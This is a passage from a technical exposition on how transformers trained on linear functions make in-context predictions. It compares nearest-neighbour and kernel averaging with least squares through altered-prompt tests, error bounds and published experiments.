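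A similar problem arises in linear regression without any standardising. In noise-free training prompts with more examples than input dimensions, the outputs always lie on one linear function, so changing a single output creates a kind of prompt that never appears in training. Valid prompts also don't determine the label weights uniquely. In the running example, the weights 0.36, 0.71, 1.07 and the weights −1.17, 0.33, 1.83 give the same prediction for every line through the origin, because Σ aᵢxᵢ is 5 for both. Training only on such lines doesn't favour either set, so the signs of the model's measured weights would be weak evidence about how it handles ordinary prompts.

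One solution is to use no more examples than input dimensions, since some linear function then fits almost any outputs. Another is to train the model on noisy outputs. A third is to change the function slightly, so that all the outputs change together and the prompt stays valid. The derivative of the prediction with respect to w is then Σ aᵢxᵢ. In the running example it is 5 for least squares, 2.92 for a Gaussian kernel average with σ = 1, 2.33 for the gradient step and 2 for three-neighbour averaging. If the model was trained on lines with an intercept, the derivative with respect to the intercept gives the sum of the weights aᵢ. This method shows whether Σ aᵢxᵢ equals the query, but it does not recover the individual weights.

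### Prompts that discriminate, and prompts that don't

Experimenters can also change the prompt and compare whole predictions. Garg and colleagues published versions of most of the tests below. Naim, Bolte and Asher added a test of scaled outputs in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2026). They used transformers trained on one-variable polynomials, including straight lines.

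The table shows the predictions derived for the running example, with σ = 1 for the Gaussian kernel and η = 0.1 for the gradient step. Least squares has no intercept unless noted. The last column lists published experiments of the same type on trained transformers, but those experiments used different prompts.

| Change to the prompt | 3-NN | Kernel average | Least squares | One gradient step | Published experiment |
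|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 5.84 | 10 | 4.67 | – |
| Query moved from 5 to 50 | 4 | 6.00 | 100 | 46.7 | Garg and colleagues |
| Query moved to 3, equal to an example | 4 | 4.99 | 6 | 2.8 | Garg and colleagues |
| Query orthogonal to all examples (several dimensions) | mean of 3 outputs | weighted mean of outputs | 0 | 0 | Garg and colleagues |
| Output of the farthest example raised by 3 | 5 | 5.85 | 11.07 (with intercept: 6.5) | 5.17 | none known |
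| 1 added to every output | 5 | 6.84 | 12.14 (with intercept: 11) | 5.67 | none known |
| Every output doubled | 8 | 11.7 | 20 | 9.33 | Garg and colleagues; Naim, Bolte and Asher |
| Every input doubled, same function | 8 | 12.00 | 20 | 37.3 | Garg and colleagues |
| Slope of the prediction as the query moves away from 5 | 0 | 0.16 | 2 | 0.93 | Garg and colleagues |

The most direct test is to move the query outside the range of the example inputs, provided that the correct answer also lies outside the range of the example outputs. In one dimension it always does unless the line is flat, but in many dimensions it often doesn't. Garg and colleagues gave all the context inputs in a prompt the same pattern of positive and negative coordinates, and drew the query without this restriction. The query then almost always lies outside the convex hull of the context inputs, but its correct output may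 still fall between two outputs in the prompt.

A query parallel to w is a stricter test. In 20 dimensions, a typical input has length about 4.5, so a parallel query of that length has a correct answer of about 4.5 times the length of w. The largest of 40 context outputs is typically only 2.2 times the length of w, so the correct answer is about twice as large as any average could be.

Moving the query in small steps shows the shape of the prediction function. Three-neighbour averaging gives a staircase, a kernel average gives a curve that levels off, and least squares gives a straight line. One gradient step also gives a straight line, but generally with the wrong slope. Hagiwara and *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* kept 50 examples fixed, moved the query through 100 points, and found that the outputs followed the least-squares line. The models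 used linear attention, but Garg and colleagues made the same kind of plot for a softmax transformer by moving the query along a random direction.

A query that repeats an example's input distinguishes least squares from three-neighbour averaging and wide kernels, but not from 1-NN or a very narrow kernel, which also return the correct output. Changing that example's output can help. If the output at input 3 changes from 6 to 9, 1-NN predicts 9 there and least squares with an intercept predicts 8.5. But with no more examples than dimensions, minimum-norm least squares fits the changed output exactly, so it makes the same prediction as 1-NN.

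A query can be orthogonal to every example in the prompt only if there are fewer examples than dimensions. The prompt then contains no information about the function in the query's direction, so least squares and the gradient step both predict 0. A softmax head that scores examples by raw dot products weights them all equally and returns their mean output. Mean error barely distinguishes these two predictions. With 19 examples in 20 dimensions, the error on the usual scale is 1 for always predicting 0 and about 1.05 for predicting the mean output. Comparing the predictions themselves is much more informative, because only the average depends on the outputs in the prompt.

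Raising the output of a distant example tests the sign of its weight. An average stays the same or rises, while the prediction from least squares with an intercept falls from 10 to 6.5. Adding a constant to all outputs tests whether the weights sum to one. They do for both averaging and least squares with an intercept, so this test is useful only for models trained on functions through the origin. When there are more examples than dimensions, adding the constant also produces a prompt that no function from those models' training fits.

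Doubling all the outputs cannot separate averaging from least squares, since every prediction doubles. It tests all the methods in the table at once. Naim, Bolte and Asher multiplied the outputs by a factor α and computed the ratio

r(α) = (mean size of the predictions after scaling) / (α · mean size before scaling)

which is 1 for all four methods. Garg and colleagues made the equivalent change by scaling w. A model with a ratio far from 1 is following none of these methods, so its failure is no evidence for averaging over fitting or the reverse. The Bayesian average over a finite set of training functions can fail this test too. Doubling the inputs as well as the outputs singles out the gradient step, whose prediction becomes eight times as large when the correct answer only doubles.

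The gradient of the prediction with respect to the query needs care. For k-NN it is zero almost everywhere. For a Gaussian kernel average of noise-free linear outputs, it is

∇ŷ = (1/σ²) C w

where C is the covariance matrix of the context inputs, computed with the kernel weights. This vector never points away from w, since w · Cw cannot be negative. A gradient that roughly agrees with w is therefore compatible with a smooth average.

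Garg and colleagues measured the cosine between the gradient and w, which is 1 when they point the same way. Least squares gives exactly 1 once the inputs span the space. With 40 examples in 20 dimensions, a very wide kernel gives about 1/√(1 + 20/40) = 0.82, and so does one gradient step. Narrower kernels give less, because fewer examples contribute. In many dimensions, a cosine near 1 is therefore good evidence against averaging. In one dimension it is no evidence, because any two slopes with the same sign have a cosine of 1. The two methods then have to be told apart by the size of the gradient, which in the running example is 0.16 for the kernel average and 2 for least squares.

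### Making the comparison fair

Two methods can have the same mean error and disagree on every prompt. If the correct answer is 10, predictions of 4 and 16 both have a squared error of 36. Akyürek and colleagues therefore compared the methods' answers to the same prompt, using a measure they call squared prediction difference. They also compared implied weight vectors, but these are not enough on their own because they would not show the steps of k-NN or the levelling off of a kernel average. In their classification experiments, Dragutinović and colleagues compared predictions and sensitivities, and measured a cosine similarity.

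Naim and colleagues gave all their one-dimensional models the same test functions and inputs, which removes chance differences between them. But they compared the models with three-neighbour averaging only by mean error. This can show whether the models are more or less accurate than the formula, but it gives little information about how similar the individual answers are.

The order of the examples can also affect a transformer's predictions, although it does not affect any of the methods in the table. Naim and colleagues found that sorting the inputs lowered the error by up to a third in some tests. An experimenter can present the same examples in several random orders and measure how much the predictions vary. This variation limits how closely any method that ignores order can match the individual predictions.

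The averaging account covers many values of k and many kernels, so rejecting k = 3 does not rule out the rest. A fair test tunes k, or the kernel's shape and bandwidth, for each number of examples and dimensions. The settings should be chosen to match the model's predictions, even if others would predict the true function better, because the hypothesis is about what the model computes. The experimenter should tune them on one set of ordinary prompts, then use the same settings on new and altered prompts.

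Standard normal inputs vary equally in every direction, so Euclidean distance and the raw dot product are natural candidates for measuring how similar two inputs are. If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, tuning the averaging method should include learning a distance.

Naim, Bolte and Asher fixed their kernel settings before testing and did not tune them on altered prompts. The bandwidth of their Gaussian kernel was the standard deviation of the training inputs, about 0.58 for inputs between −1 and 1. This is so wide that, at the input 1, the kernel average returns the line's value at 0.54 even with unlimited examples. With a bandwidth of 0.1, it would return the value at 0.92. Their comparison is therefore fair to that particular kernel average, but a tuned one could be much more accurate on ordinary prompts.

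Tests should also cover several dimensions, because averaging is often accurate in one dimension but almost never in 20. Garg and colleagues trained models in 10 to 50 dimensions, in three sizes from 0.2 to 9.5 million parameters, and tested them with twice as many examples as dimensions. Model size should vary because a small model may fail in high dimensions simply because it lacks capacity, whatever method it uses. Garg and colleagues also trained three models per setting from different random starts. In 30 or more dimensions, the three models' results differed widely on some altered prompts, so testing a single model is not enough.

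### A failed rule or a failed readout

A model might compute the right answer internally but be unable to output it, because the readout, the last step that turns an internal vector into a number, may produce only a limited range of values. Predictions can therefore level off because of averaging or because of the readout. Halving all the outputs in the prompt distinguishes the two causes. The upper limit of an average falls by half, from 6 to 3 in the running example, but a limit built into the readout does not change.

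Avoiding large numbers altogether is better still. Dividing all the inputs in the running example by ten gives context inputs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, outputs of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and a query of 0.5. The correct answer is 1, which no average of the outputs can reach, and all of these numbers are ordinary for a model trained on standard normal inputs and coefficients. The only unusual feature is how close together the examples are.

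The query parallel to w can be adapted in the same way. In 20 dimensions, if w has a third of its typical length, the correct answer is about 6.7, while the largest output among 40 examples is typically about 3.2. Since 6.7 is only 1.5 standard deviations of the training outputs, the model has often had to produce such values. A model that fails here has therefore probably failed to extrapolate from the examples, and a limited output range is an unlikely explanation.

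Naim, Bolte and Asher tested the readout by changing the network. Standard transformers normalise the last internal vector, which limits its size, before reading off the prediction. The results of removing this step from a trained model are hard to interpret, because the readout was trained on normalised vectors, so they also trained a new model without the step. If the readout were the only obstacle, the new model should have extrapolated correctly, but it failed in much the same way on steeper lines.

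They also tested whether large values caused the errors. In one test, they divided each prompt's outputs by their typical size, then multiplied the prediction by the same number, in case the model could not represent large outputs. In another, they trained a model on inputs between 0 and 1 and tested it on inputs between −1 and 0, which are unfamiliar but no larger. The model's errors still rose sharply, so this kind of failure can occur without large inputs.

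An experimenter can also fit a new readout to the internal vectors, as Fu and colleagues did for each layer of their model. If a simple readout recovers the correct answer on altered prompts that were not used to fit it, the network still contains the information, and the original readout is at least part of the problem. The new readout has to be simple because a flexible one could learn to do the regression itself.

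## The test in twenty dimensions

Garg and colleagues ran the original test in 2022 on a transformer trained on linear functions of 20 variables. The transformer's predictions were more accurate than any average of the context outputs could be. They were close to least-squares predictions on ordinary prompts, but not on all unusual ones.

### The model and its accuracy

Garg and colleagues' model had 12 layers, 8 heads per layer and 9.5 million parameters, and used the architecture of GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI language model. They trained it on the standard normal prompts described earlier, but began with easier ones with only five nonzero coordinates and 11 examples. Every 2,000 steps, they added one nonzero coordinate and two examples. This curriculum often made training about four times faster, but in 20 dimensions it hardly changed the final accuracy.

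The error measure is the squared error divided by 20, averaged over 1,280 test prompts, so always answering zero scores 1. With n < 20 examples, minimum-norm least squares scores 1 − n/20, because it recovers the part of w that lies in the span of the n inputs. The transformer's error fell at a similar rate. With 20 examples, least squares has zero error, while the transformer's error was 0.02, falling to 0.0006 with 40 examples. The square roots of these errors show that the transformer typically missed by about 14 percent of the size of a typical answer with 20 examples and about 2.4 percent with 40.

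Garg and colleagues found that training on only 10,000 different weight vectors was enough to produce a model with error close to the original's, although the best of those vectors would leave an error of about 0.5 on a new function. Training on a million different prompts was also enough.

### Why averaging fails in twenty dimensions

Garg and colleagues plotted three-neighbour averaging as a baseline, and its error was far higher than the transformer's. The reason follows from a short calculation. If the label weights aᵢ depend only on the inputs, an average returns the function's value at m = Σ aᵢxᵢ, the weighted mean of the context inputs, so it misses the correct answer by w · (x_query − m). The coefficients of w are independent with variance 1, so averaging the squared miss over all functions gives

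normalised error = ‖x_query − m‖² / d

For k-NN, m is the mean of the k nearest inputs. In 20 dimensions, even these are far from the query. The squared distance between two random inputs averages 40 and is below 20 only about 3 percent of the time. The nearest of 40 examples is therefore typically about as far from the query as the origin is, so 1-NN has an error of about 1, no better than always answering zero. Averaging three neighbours cancels some of their scatter, giving an error of about 0.8 with 20 examples and 0.7 with 40, according to a normal approximation. Tuning k lowers the error with 40 examples only to about two thirds.

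A learned distance or a smooth kernel cannot close this gap, because the weighted mean m reaches no further in the query's direction than the furthest example. A typical query has length 4.5, while the furthest of 40 examples reaches about 2.2 in that direction. So m is at least 2.3 from the query, and the error is at least 2.3²/20, or about 0.26, which is more than 400 times the transformer's error.

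That bound assumes that the weights do not depend on the outputs. But even if a model could choose new positive weights for every prompt, knowing the correct answer, its prediction would have to stay within the range of the context outputs. With 40 examples, the correct answer lies outside that range in about 5 percent of prompts, and the misses on those prompts alone would produce a mean error of about 0.015, about 25 times the transformer's. Because the transformer's error is lower than any average can achieve, comparing mean errors on ordinary prompts is enough to rule out every version of the averaging account for this model.

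The same figures are also evidence against a single gradient step. The baseline that Garg and colleagues called "averaging", which estimates w from the products yᵢxᵢ, has an expected error of (d + 1)/n, or 0.53 at 40 examples. Multiplying the estimate by the best constant lowers the error only to 0.34. The bounds do not apply to models that average internal quantities and process them further.

### Examples in one orthant, query in another

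Garg and colleagues tested for nearest-neighbour search most directly by putting all the context inputs in one orthant, a region of space in which every coordinate has a fixed sign, like a quadrant of the plane. The query almost always lay in a different orthant. The transformer's error was 0.062 with 20 examples and 0.004 with 40. They concluded that the model was not using a variant of nearest-neighbour search, because such a method would have had a much larger error, as their three-neighbour baseline did.

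The geometry excludes even a kernel with a learned distance. Failing to match one baseline would not be enough to exclude it. Any weighted mean m of points in an orthant stays in that orthant. In the coordinates where the query has the opposite sign, m is at least as far from the query as zero is. About half the coordinates are like this, and on average they contribute half of the query's squared length, so any average whose weights are based on the inputs has an error of at least 0.5. A very wide kernel, which returns nearly the mean of all the outputs, has an error of about 1.65.

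Weights that depend on the outputs don't help much either. Restricting the inputs to one orthant moves the context outputs away from zero and narrows their range, and the correct answer then lies outside that range in about three prompts out of ten. An average can't fall outside the range, so even the best possible one would have an error above 0.2.

One gradient step fails even more clearly. The context inputs now share a large component in the direction of their signs, where their mean square is about 13 instead of 1. A step scaled for the training inputs would overestimate the slope in that direction by a factor of about 13 and have an error above 7.

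The test is also fair to the model in one respect, because each input is of a kind that appeared in training and only the combination is unusual. Garg and colleagues wrote that the mismatch does not affect the model. That is a little too strong, since the error was three times its ordinary value at 20 examples and almost seven times at 40. But the error was still only about an eighth of the bound for averages based on the inputs at 20 examples, and less than a hundredth of it at 40.

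### Repeated queries, orthogonal queries and gradients

When the query repeated one of the context inputs, the errors were 0.001, 0.001 and 0.0005 at 10, 20 and 40 examples. With 10 examples and an ordinary query, even least squares has an error of 0.5, so the model clearly used the repeated example. Three-neighbour averaging would have an error of about 0.34 at 40 examples, by the distance formula, because two other examples supply two thirds of its prediction. But 1-NN and an induction head that copies the matching output would also have errors near zero. So would a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1, because in 20 dimensions the other examples are too far away to get much weight. The result therefore excludes only averages that give substantial weight to several examples.

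The result for queries orthogonal to all the examples is weaker still. The model's error was close to 1, the best possible value, but so was the error of the smallest model, which has 0.2 million parameters. With 19 examples, three-neighbour averaging would have an error of about 1.2, but averaging all the outputs would do almost as well as the model.

The gradient test rules out smooth kernels more firmly. With 20 or more examples, the gradient of the model's prediction aligned almost perfectly with w. With a very wide kernel, the cosine between the gradient and w would be only about 0.71 at 20 examples. With fewer than 20 examples, the model's gradient aligned with the projection of w onto the directions that the inputs span, which is the weight vector found by minimum-norm least squares.

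A learned distance would not fix this. It multiplies the gradient of a Gaussian kernel average by a fixed matrix, but the gradient also depends on the weighted covariance of the inputs, which changes from prompt to prompt, so no single matrix can cancel it in every prompt. The gradient of k-NN is zero almost everywhere, so it has no direction to compare.

Comparing directions doesn't measure how steep the prediction is, so Garg and colleagues also moved the query along a random line in three prompts. The predictions followed the true function, or its projection, as long as the query wasn't much beyond the usual range of lengths. In another test, the error rose little when they doubled the query's length or divided it by up to 16. At double length, more than a quarter of the correct answers lie outside the range of the context outputs, so averaging those outputs would have increased the error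 a lot.

### A characteristic error of least squares

Many methods can make accurate predictions, so a mistake that the model shares with one method can be more informative. Garg and colleagues trained the model on noise-free prompts, then added noise with variance 1 to the context outputs. On such data, the error of least squares falls as examples are added, rises to a peak near 20 examples, then falls again, a pattern called double descent.

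The peak appears because 20 examples just determine the 20 coefficients. Least squares then fits the noise exactly, and if the inputs nearly line up in some direction, a small amount of noise produces a huge coefficient. For standard normal inputs and more than 21 examples, the expected error due to noise is

1 / (n − 21)

on the normalised scale. This is 0.053 at 40 examples, 0.25 at 25 and 1 at 22.

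Averaging produces no such peak. If the weights aᵢ are positive, sum to one and depend only on the inputs, the noise adds Σ aᵢ²/20 to the error, and this added error is at most 0.05. With three-neighbour averaging, the noise adds about 0.017 at any prompt length.

The transformer's error showed the double descent pattern, following least squares closely except near 20 examples. This is strong evidence against a kernel average with any fixed distance. It also shows that whatever makes the model accurate on clean data has the same weakness as least squares. Ridge regression with a suitable penalty would have avoided the peak, but training on noise-free data did not reward avoiding it.

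The behaviour changes with the training data. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, trained a model of the same size with noisy outputs and tested it on clean ones. Its error was similar to that of ridge regression and higher than that of a model trained without noise.

### Where the model departs from least squares

Garg and colleagues also multiplied either the weight vector or all the inputs in a prompt, including the query, by a constant. The errors at 40 examples were:

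| Factor | Weight vector scaled | Inputs scaled |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.0012 | 0.30 |
| 1/2 | 0.0008 | 0.013 |
| 2 | 0.0016 | 0.043 |
| 3 | 0.0278 | 0.58 |

Tripling the weights and tripling the inputs have the same effect on the outputs, so large outputs can't explain why the model's error is about 20 times higher in the last column. The two changes are equivalent for least squares, which has zero error in every cell. They are also equivalent for k-NN, because multiplying all the inputs by the same number doesn't change which neighbours are nearest. The results are therefore evidence against both least squares and k-NN as exact descriptions of the model.

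A rule with a built-in length scale could produce such a difference, for example a Gaussian kernel with a fixed bandwidth or gradient descent with a fixed step size. The results on ordinary prompts rule out the kernel. It seems more likely that the model approximates least squares with internal settings suited to the usual size of the inputs.

Skewed inputs caused a different failure. Garg and colleagues chose 20 perpendicular directions at random for each prompt and made the variance in the i-th direction proportional to 1/i², keeping the average squared length of the inputs the same. The model matched least squares up to about 10 examples. After that its error levelled off, while the error of least squares kept falling to zero.

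Averaging has its best chance on the skewed prompts. About 85 percent of their variance lies in only three directions, so the nearest examples are much closer to the query than usual. The transformer's error was less than half that of the nearest-neighbour baseline in most cases, but a kernel with a well-chosen bandwidth might also improve on that baseline considerably. The results on skewed prompts therefore don't rule out a smooth average on their own. They are better evidence that the model isn't using exact least squares.

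The model can predict accurately even when the inputs' variance is uneven across directions. In another test, Garg and colleagues drew all the inputs from a random 10-dimensional subspace, so half of the directions had no variance. The errors were 0.036, 0.0014 and 0.00057 at 10, 20 and 40 examples. Least squares needs only 10 examples here because further inputs are redundant. The model's error was also low by that point, although ordinary prompts with up to 20 examples never contain redundant inputs.

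Theory suggests why small but non-zero variances are harder. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* gives a formula for an idealised model with L layers, trained on one fixed input distribution and tested on another. If the training inputs had variance 1 in every direction and the test inputs have variance λ in one of them, the formula in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) leaves an error of

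λ(1 − λ)²ᴸ

from that direction (with weight vectors of variance 1). At λ = 0 there is nothing to get wrong, and at λ = 1 the model is exactly right. At λ = 0.05, ten layers still leave about a third of the error that answering zero would leave. Above λ = 2, each added layer makes matters worse. With tripled inputs λ is 9, and the formula predicts an astronomical error for a deep model. The transformer's error of 0.58 was much lower, so it must adapt to the prompt better than this model does.

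*Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) also finds, for a simplified transformer, that changing the covariance of the inputs harms performance but changing their mean does not. This only roughly fits the contrast between the skewed prompts and the orthant prompts, because restricting inputs to an orthant changes their covariance as well as their mean.

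### Replications with other training data and architectures

If narrow training data cause the trouble with skewed inputs, broader data should fix it. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in *Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?* with transformers of the same size, but trained them on skewed inputs, with new random directions in every prompt. These transformers closely matched least squares on skewed prompts and on the other altered prompts tested, including those with examples in one orthant. This held for up to 40 examples, the length used in training. With longer prompts the error generally rose, though only slightly in two of the three training runs.

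Models trained on ordinary inputs were less robust, as Garg and colleagues had found. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because Grazzi and colleagues used a different learning-rate schedule for those models and trained only one of each type. Still, it shows that a standard transformer can handle skewed inputs, and that the plateau is not a limit of the architecture.

Grazzi and colleagues also tested Mamba, which reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running summary of fixed size. Mamba has no attention, so it can't retrieve earlier examples and weight them by similarity, but it matched the transformer up to 40 examples. Its predecessor S4, which updates its summary the same way whatever the input contains, did much worse. *Probing In-Context Learning* later found that Mamba came close to the transformer on linear regression, though it learned more slowly at first. Accurate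 in-context regression therefore does not depend on a softmax average over the examples.

Fu and colleagues also trained an LSTM, an older recurrent network with a small running memory, in the same way as their transformers. It learned to use the examples, but its error was much higher than the transformers' error, and about the same as that of iterative Newton after five steps. Transformers with one head per layer could imitate least squares in 20 dimensions with internal vectors of length 32 or 64, but not with shorter ones.

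### How close to least squares is close enough?

Hill and colleagues repeated the experiment in 20 dimensions with up to 40 examples. Once the examples outnumbered the dimensions, least squares had an error several orders of magnitude lower than the transformer's, even on ordinary prompts. They took this as clear evidence that transformers do not carry out least squares.

But Garg and colleagues had reported the same gap, with an error of 0.0006 for the transformer and zero for least squares, and any procedure with imprecise arithmetic would show one. Liu, Grogan and colleagues, in *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, found that the transformers' error levelled off at about 10⁻⁵, nine orders of magnitude above that of gradient descent. They traced part of the difficulty to the transformers' trouble learning to multiply even pairs of numbers precisely. The gap rules out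 an exact computation of least squares, but we can't tell from it whether the model approximates least squares or does something else that is nearly as accurate.

The experiments with changed training data are more informative. Hill and colleagues trained a transformer on inputs from a 10-dimensional subspace and tested it on inputs from the 10 perpendicular directions. Least squares works equally well in both subspaces, and so does k-NN, though it is much less accurate. The transformer did well in the familiar subspace and badly in the other one. When they blended the two kinds of input, its error rose gradually as the unfamiliar share increased.

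The failure in this version of the test may come from how the model reads its inputs, and so reveal little about the procedure it then applies to them. For nearly all of training, the inputs have no component in the unfamiliar directions, so gradient descent makes almost no adjustment to how the learned map into the transformer handles those directions.

Hill and colleagues also restricted the weight vectors instead of the inputs, which avoids this objection, and the results were nearly the same. They fitted a linear function to the predictions of a model trained this way to find its implied weight vector. The vector's component within the subspace used in training had an average length of 0.35, and its perpendicular component averaged 0.04. If no training function had a slope in some direction, the Bayesian prediction is a slope of zero there, which neither plain least squares nor k-NN produces.

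Other studies have found similar results. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) reports that a 12-layer transformer trained on 20 examples in five dimensions was much more sensitive than gradient descent to unfamiliar outputs. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) reports that larger transformers trained from different random starts had similar accuracy on ordinary prompts, but responded to deliberately altered prompts differently from one another and from least squares. Least squares therefore describes these models' predictions well near their training data, but does not fully describe their algorithm.

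None of this suggests that the model Garg and colleagues trained averages the nearest examples. Transformers can learn to find a nearest neighbour. *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs* includes a task in 10 dimensions, with prompts of 100 points, on which the nearest-neighbour rule is always right. A transformer trained on that task reached 100 percent accuracy, while the four other architectures reached between 79 and 91 percent. The model that Garg and colleagues trained learned a different procedure because it was trained on linear functions, where a different procedure works better.

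## The test in one dimension

Averaging is much more likely to work when each input is a single number, because a prompt then usually contains examples close to the query. With 40 example inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution, the nearest one to a query near 0 is typically about 0.03 away. Naim and colleagues tested three-neighbour averaging on lines f(x) = ax + b. Averaging was less accurate than their largest model on lines like those in training, but far more accurate on steeper lines.

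### Errors inside and outside the training range

The researchers trained more than 30 GPT-2-style models from scratch, with 1 to 12 layers. Each model saw 32 million lines with 41 points per line, or about 1.3 billion points. In the main experiment, the slope a, the intercept b and the inputs all came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For the test, Naim and colleagues kept the inputs the same but drew a and b with a standard deviation σ between 1 and 10. They used 100 lines for each σ and 64 prompts for each line. The mean squared errors were:

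| Predictor | σ = 1 | σ = 3 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-neighbour averaging | 0.03 | 0.27 | 4.01 |
| Transformer, 12 layers, 8 heads | 0.0 | 0.3 | 73.5 |
| Transformer, 1 layer, 1 head | 0.1 | 5.1 | 153.2 |
| Always answering zero | 2.19 | 19.22 | 199.31 |

The error of averaging stays between 1 and 2 percent of the error of always answering zero. The 12-layer model's error rises from almost zero to 37 percent of that same baseline.

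Averaging's error relative to always answering zero is the same for every σ, apart from chance differences between the lines drawn, because both errors grow in proportion to the outputs. If m is the mean of the three nearest inputs, the average misses by a(x_query − m), since the weights sum to one and the intercept cancels. Its expected squared error is therefore σ² times a number that depends only on the inputs, while always answering zero has an expected squared error of 2σ². Least squares has zero error for every σ.

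The same reasoning can test the transformers. If a model's label weights depended only on the inputs, its error would grow about 11-fold between σ = 3 and σ = 10. The 12-layer model's error grew more than 200-fold, so over this range it does not compute k-NN, a kernel average with a fixed distance, or least squares. The success of averaging on steep lines is no evidence that the model averages, because the model does not succeed on them.

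The one-layer model does worse than averaging even at σ = 1, but it has no obvious way to carry out the procedure, which needs one layer to copy the inputs and another to compare them with the query. A model with two attention layers and no feed-forward networks can do both. Naim and colleagues trained such a model, with eight heads, on coefficients and inputs between −1 and 1. Its error was 0.10 at σ = 1 and 103.6 at σ = 10. At σ = 10, always answering zero gave an error of 128.5, and fixed label weights would have given about 10.

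### Which prompts the averages cover

The comparison between averaging and the transformers may not be fair. The transformers' errors cover every prediction from the third onwards, so they include prompts with only two examples. On such a prompt, three-neighbour averaging takes the mean of both outputs, and its expected squared error is 1.5σ². At σ = 1, these prompts alone would add 1.5/41, or about 0.04, to the mean over the series, which is more than the published 0.03.

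The published figure therefore seems to cover only long prompts. A rough calculation gives an error of 0.03 to 0.04 with 40 examples, but about 0.2 over all the lengths used for the transformers. With the larger error, averaging would become more accurate than the 12-layer model at around σ = 6 instead of σ = 3, and the one-layer model would be more accurate than averaging at σ = 1. The main pattern still holds, since 0.2σ² is 20 at σ = 10, well below 73.5.

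The choice of k matters too. Naim and colleagues fixed k at 3, but the outputs contain no noise, so including distant neighbours helps little. With two examples, 1-NN has an expected error of about 0.9σ², compared with 1.5σ² for the mean of both outputs.

At σ = 3, the published errors of averaging and the 12-layer transformer are almost equal, at 0.27 and 0.3, but their predictions need not be similar. With 40 examples, roughly three quarters of averaging's error comes from the one in twenty queries that lie outside the range of the context inputs. The transformer's error depends much more on how large the correct output is.

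An appendix compares individual predictions. In one case, the function was f(x) = x, with context inputs 0.0144, −0.4471 and −0.6244 and query −0.5978. The trained model predicted −0.5951, while the three-neighbour formula gives −0.3524. The formula is clearly wrong here for k = 3, but the correct answer, −0.5978, lies between two of the context outputs, so other weighted averages can produce it. A Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 0.08 predicts −0.597, which is slightly closer to the correct answer than the model's prediction.

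### A bound for every average

A later experiment by Naim, Bolte and Asher allows a much stronger test. They trained a 12-layer model on lines with coefficients and inputs drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, and reported its error to more decimal places. On new prompts from the same distribution, with 2 to 40 examples, the mean squared error was 0.000009.

No average of the context outputs could be this accurate. With n examples, the query lies outside the range of the context inputs with probability 2/(n + 1). The correct output then lies outside the range of the context outputs, unless the line is flat, and no average can get closer to it than the output of the outermost example. For uniform inputs, the expected squared distance from the query to that example, counting zero whenever the query is inside the range, is

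16 / ((n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3))

Multiplying by the mean of a², which is 1/3, and averaging over n = 2 to 40 gives 0.0057. The transformer's error is more than 600 times smaller.

The bound holds even if the positive weights in the average change with every prompt, so it rules out averaging as an explanation of this model's behavior on ordinary prompts. This result does not depend on the high dimensions that make averaging so inaccurate in the experiments of Garg and colleagues.

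The earlier plots support the same conclusion. On f(x) = x with inputs between −5 and 5, Naim and colleagues observed that their 12-layer model could often predict correctly from only two examples. Predicting the mean of the two example outputs would give an expected squared error of 12.5.

### Does the model use the whole prompt?

Naim and colleagues also used the models' attention patterns to argue against three-neighbour averaging. The last layer spread its attention nearly evenly over the examples, whereas a head that averaged three neighbours would put a third of its weight on each of them and none on the rest. This makes a three-neighbour average unlikely in the last layer, but an earlier layer could still have selected neighbours, so the attention pattern is weaker evidence than the predictions. Attention was also nearly even in the pairs of heads that He and colleagues studied, which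 fit a line by subtracting one average from another.

All the models became less accurate on prompts longer than those in training. The researchers concluded that the models use the entire sequence, because a model that used only a small, fixed group of examples should not have been affected. But GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position in the sequence, and training never adjusts the vectors for positions beyond the training length. Any procedure, including a search for the nearest examples, could fail at those positions.

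The researchers also observed that a model does not revise its earlier predictions when the prompt supplies more points. This follows from the causal mask, so it doesn't distinguish averaging from fitting. A 12-layer network without attention failed to learn from the examples, but this doesn't distinguish them either, since only attention can carry information from the examples to the query.

### Boundary values

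The study's most important new observation is that the models' predictions level off at an upper and a lower limit. Naim and colleagues called these limits boundary values and found them in all their models, including those with only attention layers. They are easiest to recognise after training on a uniform distribution. If a, b and x all lie between −5 and 5, the largest possible output is 5 × 5 + 5 = 30 and the smallest is −30. On f(x) = 9x, a 12-layer model trained this way followed the line until the outputs reached about 30 or −30, and then predicted a nearly constant value.

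Further out, the predictions became erratic. The researchers described a margin, α, that differs between models. The prediction stays near the upper limit when the correct output exceeds it by less than α, but is effectively random when the outputs in the prompt exceed it by more than α. The same 12-layer model behaved this way on f(x) = 40x + 40.

A kernel average also levels off, but at a limit set by the outputs in the prompt. In one test, Naim and colleagues gave two smaller models the function f(x) = 9.4x with inputs between −5 and 5. Outputs in this range can reach 47, and more than a third are above 30 or below −30. For a query near 5, averaging the nearest of 40 examples would normally give an answer well above 40. The models' answers leveled off near 30, so their limit came from training, not from the outputs in the prompt.

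The limits depend on the model as well as on the data. On f(x) = 10x, the 12-layer model levelled off at about ±13.7 and a six-layer model at about ±12. The limit is not always the largest output seen in training. A normal distribution has no maximum, and the largest of 1.3 billion outputs in the main experiment would be somewhere around 19.

### The case against linear regression

Naim and colleagues rejected linear regression for the same models. The accuracy of least squares does not depend on any training distribution, but the models' accuracy did. For test inputs between −1 and 1 and σ = 10, the errors were:

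| Model | Training distribution | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 12 layers | Normal | 73.9 |
| 12 layers | Uniform, −5 to 5 | 64.4 |
| 12 layers | Two-peaked | 30.2 |
| 6 layers | Uniform, −5 to 5 | 15.1 |

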